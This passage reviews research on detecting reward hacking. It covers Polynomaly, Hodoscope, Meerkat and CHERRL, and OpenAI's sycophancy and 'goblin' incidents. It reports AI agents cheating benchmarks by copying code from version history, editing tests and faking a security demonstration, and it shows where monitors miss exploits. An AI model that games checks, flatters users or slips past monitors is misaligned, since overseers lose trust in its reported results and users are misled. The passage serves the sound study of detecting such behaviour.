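Researchers test detectors in three ways that are easy to confuse. In a *known-exploit test*, the designers know the exploit and can build the detector around it. In a *withheld-type test*, they know the exploit but keep it out of the detector's training data and instructions. In an *open search*, nobody knows of the exploit until the detector leads someone to it.

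Only an open search can show that a detector finds exploits its designers did not foresee. But it can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many exploits remain undiscovered. A withheld-type test can measure recall, but only for exploits that somebody has already thought of.

Most published results come from tests on exploits that were already known. Miao and colleagues, for example, labelled three kinds of bad response that they had chosen in advance. Akter and colleagues found that their system of six detectors missed some novel exploits, but they did not report how many it caught.

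### Exploits withheld from training

*RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets on reward hacking, trains language models as monitors on some of the datasets, and tests them on the others. This tests detection of new kinds of exploit only if the held-out datasets contain kinds that the training datasets lack.

An experiment by the research group EleutherAI is closer to a known-exploit test than a withheld-type one, even though it set aside ten of its 26 kinds of exploit for testing. The researchers generated programming problems with these exploits, then tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which kinds a model would learn to use.

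Researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits and had it generate reasoning that led to them. They then gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model and estimated how likely it was to produce both the words and the exploit without help. The trend in these estimates separated the exploits that later emerged from those that didn't, with an AUC of 1.00.

However, the researchers had fine-tuned the copy on the ten test exploits, so the method needed examples of what it was predicting. There were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI considers the task too easy and warns that a model can find exploits that nobody is monitoring.

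Early exploits in the experiment also often looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, the model's reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of 56 exploits. By checkpoint 44, this was true of only 16.7% of 192. A monitor that searches for stated intent would therefore miss many exploits early on, when catching them is most useful.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

A detector can work without examples of exploitation if it has an example of good behaviour. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced the Polynomaly benchmark, which is built on this idea.

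The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained policies of many sizes on each reward. In five of the nine cases, larger policies earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain policy size, which the researchers call a phase transition.

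In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller policies merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Nothing in their behaviour hinted that larger policies would stop the car on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

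For Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues gave the detector one small or medium-sized policy they trusted. The detector had to classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers had labelled these policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases, which made the task easier.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and regularly compare its action probabilities, Q, with those of the trusted policy in the same situation, P. They use one of two distances:

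Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M is the average of P and Q

Hellinger distance = ½ × the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all actions

Suppose the trusted COVID policy has an 80% probability of keeping restrictions as they are, a 10% probability of tightening them and a 10% probability of loosening them. The unknown policy has an 80% probability of tightening them and a 10% probability each of keeping or loosening them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then 0.31 nats and the Hellinger distance is 0.33. Both would be zero if the policies assigned the same probabilities.

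A detector scores each policy by either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these distances. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the best F1 at any threshold. The last column gives the F1 from flagging every policy.

| Task and flaw | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.810 / 0.824 | 0.810 / 0.824 | 0.762 / 0.824 | 0.824 |
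| Merging, only part of the road measured | 9 of 16 | 0.746 / 0.818 | 0.746 / 0.818 | 0.571 / 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 0.527 / 0.583 | 0.554 / 0.646 | 0.714 / 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.889 / 0.900 | 0.889 / 0.900 | 0.741 / 0.857 | 0.857 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.452 / 0.706 | 0.595 / 0.750 | 0.881 / 0.923 | 0.632 |

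The F1 scores make the detectors look better than they are. On the first task, all three only match the score from flagging every policy. The AUCs are more informative, but every detector falls below 0.6 on at least one task. The best detector also changes from task to task, so a developer without labels would not know which to use. The samples are small too. The first task has only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so ranking one more pair correctly raises the AUC by almost 0.05.

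Polynomaly tested detectors that had received no description of the flaws, and they only partly succeeded. The detectors measure how differently a policy acts, so they could also flag a policy that had found a better way to do the task.

### Comparing groups of agents

Researchers can look for exploits without examples of trusted behaviour to compare against if several groups of agents have attempted similar tasks. The tool in *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) finds actions that one group takes much more often than the others and shows them to a person, who decides whether they are exploits.

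The tool splits each agent's record into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action and its likely purpose but leaves out the names of files and libraries, so that the same kind of search in two projects gets nearly the same summary. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers. Another algorithm uses these lists to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.

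The tool then estimates f, the density of each group's actions at every point on the map, and calculates

difference for group g = f for group g − average f for the other groups

If one area of the map contains 8% of one model's actions and an average of 0.5% of the other models', the difference is 7.5 percentage points and the area appears in red. A reviewer can click on points there to read the original actions. The tool can also suggest a reading order that favours large differences but avoids actions close to those already on the list.

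Zhong and colleagues used this method to find an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that deletes code from software libraries and has agents rewrite it. The libraries' version history was still available, so an agent could copy the original code from it. When the researchers compared the models, a cluster of commands for reading that history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. They reported the flaw, and the maintainers removed the history and retested the models.

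| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the other models lost two each. Luck could explain part of a two-task loss, especially since the researchers listed only the affected models. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because its running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer copy.

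This open search succeeded, and the researchers also recovered two sets of exploits that other work had already documented. One set came from ImpossibleBench, whose programming tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. The tool separated several ways of cheating, including editing the tests and adding code for special cases. The other set came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, where a faulty set-up had let the model iQuest-Coder-V1 read future fixes in the version history.

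Zhong and colleagues call these tests blind because the tool had no description of the exploits. But Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench. The Commit0 result is better evidence, because the people reading the map already knew what cheating on ImpossibleBench looked like.

### How much people had to read

Each investigation took the researchers less than ten minutes and required them to read at most 12 actions. They also measured how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, before reaching a clear exploit:

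| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits as a share of the group's actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

These counts assume the reviewer is already looking at the right group. Commit0 had 15 models, so a reviewer without a suspect might have to check 15 maps. On two of the three benchmarks, comparing groups also worked only slightly better than reading the densest areas first.

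The outlier detector did worse than the full method on all three benchmarks, even though the researchers used the known exploits to choose its best setting. It learned the clusters in the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. This ranking picks out one-off oddities as readily as exploits. An agent that has learned an exploit tends to repeat it, so the useful sign is an action that is common in one group and rare in the others.

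A language model can also miss an exploit that hasn't been described to it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the version history on SWE-bench, and Claude called this "a routine investigation step". After they described the known exploit, Claude flagged the action immediately. This was only one example, but it shows how a detector can pass a test in which the exploit is described and miss the same behaviour when it isn't.

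Once people have found an exploit, they can describe it to an automated judge. The researchers added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the judges' instructions. This raised GPT-4o-mini's AUC from 0.619 to 0.684 but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.967 to 0.926. They suggest the examples made the stronger model focus too narrowly on those kinds of cheating.

The tool also misses exploits that every group uses at the same rate, because it looks for differences between groups. An exploit that appears in a single run may not form a visible cluster. Analysing 11,855 actions cost only about $35, and cheaper models did about as well. A developer could presumably compare early and late checkpoints from one training run in the same way, although Zhong and colleagues compared only different models and different versions of a task.

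### Searching for violations described in words

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meerkat, a system for developers who know roughly what to look for but not what form it will take. The user describes a violation, such as cheating on a task, in ordinary language. Meerkat sorts the agents' records into nested clusters, and an AI agent explores them, compares related records and scores how likely each is to be part of a violation.

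The researchers ran it on 364 records from the submission that then ranked first on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They found that the submission's developers had given the agent a file of notes that clearly contained the correct answers to two tasks. When the researchers replaced every result that referred to this file with one from the next-best submission using the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and the submission dropped to 14th place. The developers started the cheating, although the agent copied the answers.

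Meerkat also found cheating by the models themselves. On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, it identified 16 cases among 464 successful runs, about four times as many as earlier audits had suggested. On BountyBench, another security benchmark, it found the first documented case of cheating, in which an agent that couldn't run the vulnerable program built a fake demonstration that passed the automatic check.

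The researchers confirmed these findings by hand. The Terminal-Bench and BountyBench searches did not need a description of the particular exploit, but the user still had to name the general category. Earlier audits had already documented cheating on CyBench, so the result there mainly shows better recall. In separate tests on coordinated misuse, Meerkat detected much less when an adversary disguised the records.

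### Finding when exploitation began

In the test environment CHERRL, the detector instead has to find the training step at which exploitation began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a small policy receives an AI judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer has a planted feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus.

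The researchers placed the onset at the first step where two measures both pass their thresholds: the bonus's average contribution to the reward, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478.

Exploitation started later in runs where, early in training, the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones. In two such runs, the odds of finding the feature were a little over half as high in good answers, and exploitation began after step 450. In three other runs, the odds were about the same in good and bad answers, and exploitation began by step 116.

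The detectors had access to the prompts, answers and scores, but not to which feature earned the bonus. The specialised reviewer, RHDA, compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and writes code to count how often it occurs. It then checks the steps in between to narrow down when the exploitation began. Its best version missed the starting point by 20 steps on average, while general-purpose coding agents missed it by 33 to 70.

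Two simpler monitors evaluated each step separately, and both missed three of the six runs. Giving one of them the reward score did not help. Its average error on the runs it caught was 100 steps, compared with 72 for the monitor without the score.

This mostly tests RHDA on withheld types of exploitation, and RHDA did well. However, one of RHDA's tools checks for signs of bias, and the test would be easier if the tool's designers had these features in mind. The comparison also covered only runs with exploitation, so it didn't measure false alarms.

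### What companies noticed in their own models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

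OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

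OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The case shows that even a known exploit can get through if nobody tests for it. It also shows a limit of using user ratings as a second check, since the trial measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed these words asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT after the GPT-5.1 release.

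OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when it compared different groups of responses. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The company then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that contained them. The habit had spread from Nerdy responses to responses without that personality.

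Nobody had described this exploit beforehand, and people noticed it before any detector flagged it. They also had to judge which other creatures were part of it. Mentions of raccoons and pigeons turned out to be symptoms, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI has since tried to find such surprises before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next response, and run an automated audit on the results. They report that this method would have revealed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. They already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the analysis, so this was not a search for unknown behaviour.

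Finding a behaviour also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how common it will be. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that monitored internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

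### Would a score fence have fired?

Nobody tested a fence on any of these cases, so what follows is inference. A fence would probably have had the best chance in Pan and colleagues' simulations, where the proxy reward rose sharply at the phase transitions. A fence based on smaller policies' scores might have flagged the larger ones, if the rise was big compared with the usual variation between episodes. In another of their traffic experiments, finer control of the car lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so a fence would have had nothing to detect.

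On Commit0, the five affected models' original scores have quartiles of 25% and 50%, which puts the upper fence at 125%, a score no model could reach. MiniMax-M2.5's 50% was not suspiciously high, since GPT-5.2-Codex scored the same after the maintainers fixed the flaw. The top score on Terminal-Bench was also unremarkable. The corrected score would have ranked 14th, so 13 other submissions must have scored between 71.7% and 81.8%.

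An outlier threshold applied to single attempts would do no better when the reward is only pass or fail. ImpossibleBench is a partial exception, but only because its designers made the tasks impossible, so every pass is an exploit. If fewer than a quarter of attempts passed, the interquartile-range rule would flag all of those passes.

In CHERRL, the total reward cannot exceed 1.5 if the judge's own score runs from 0 to 1. Quartiles of 0.3 and 0.7 would put the outlier fence at 1.9, which no reward could reach.

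OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and the goblins don't include the reward scores of individual responses. Sycophancy probably raised many scores by a modest amount, and a rolling fence would have risen with them. OpenAI contrasts the goblin habit with faults that show up as a spike in a training metric. The reward also did not favour the creature words in almost a quarter of the datasets, so their advantage was probably too small and inconsistent to push many responses past a fence.
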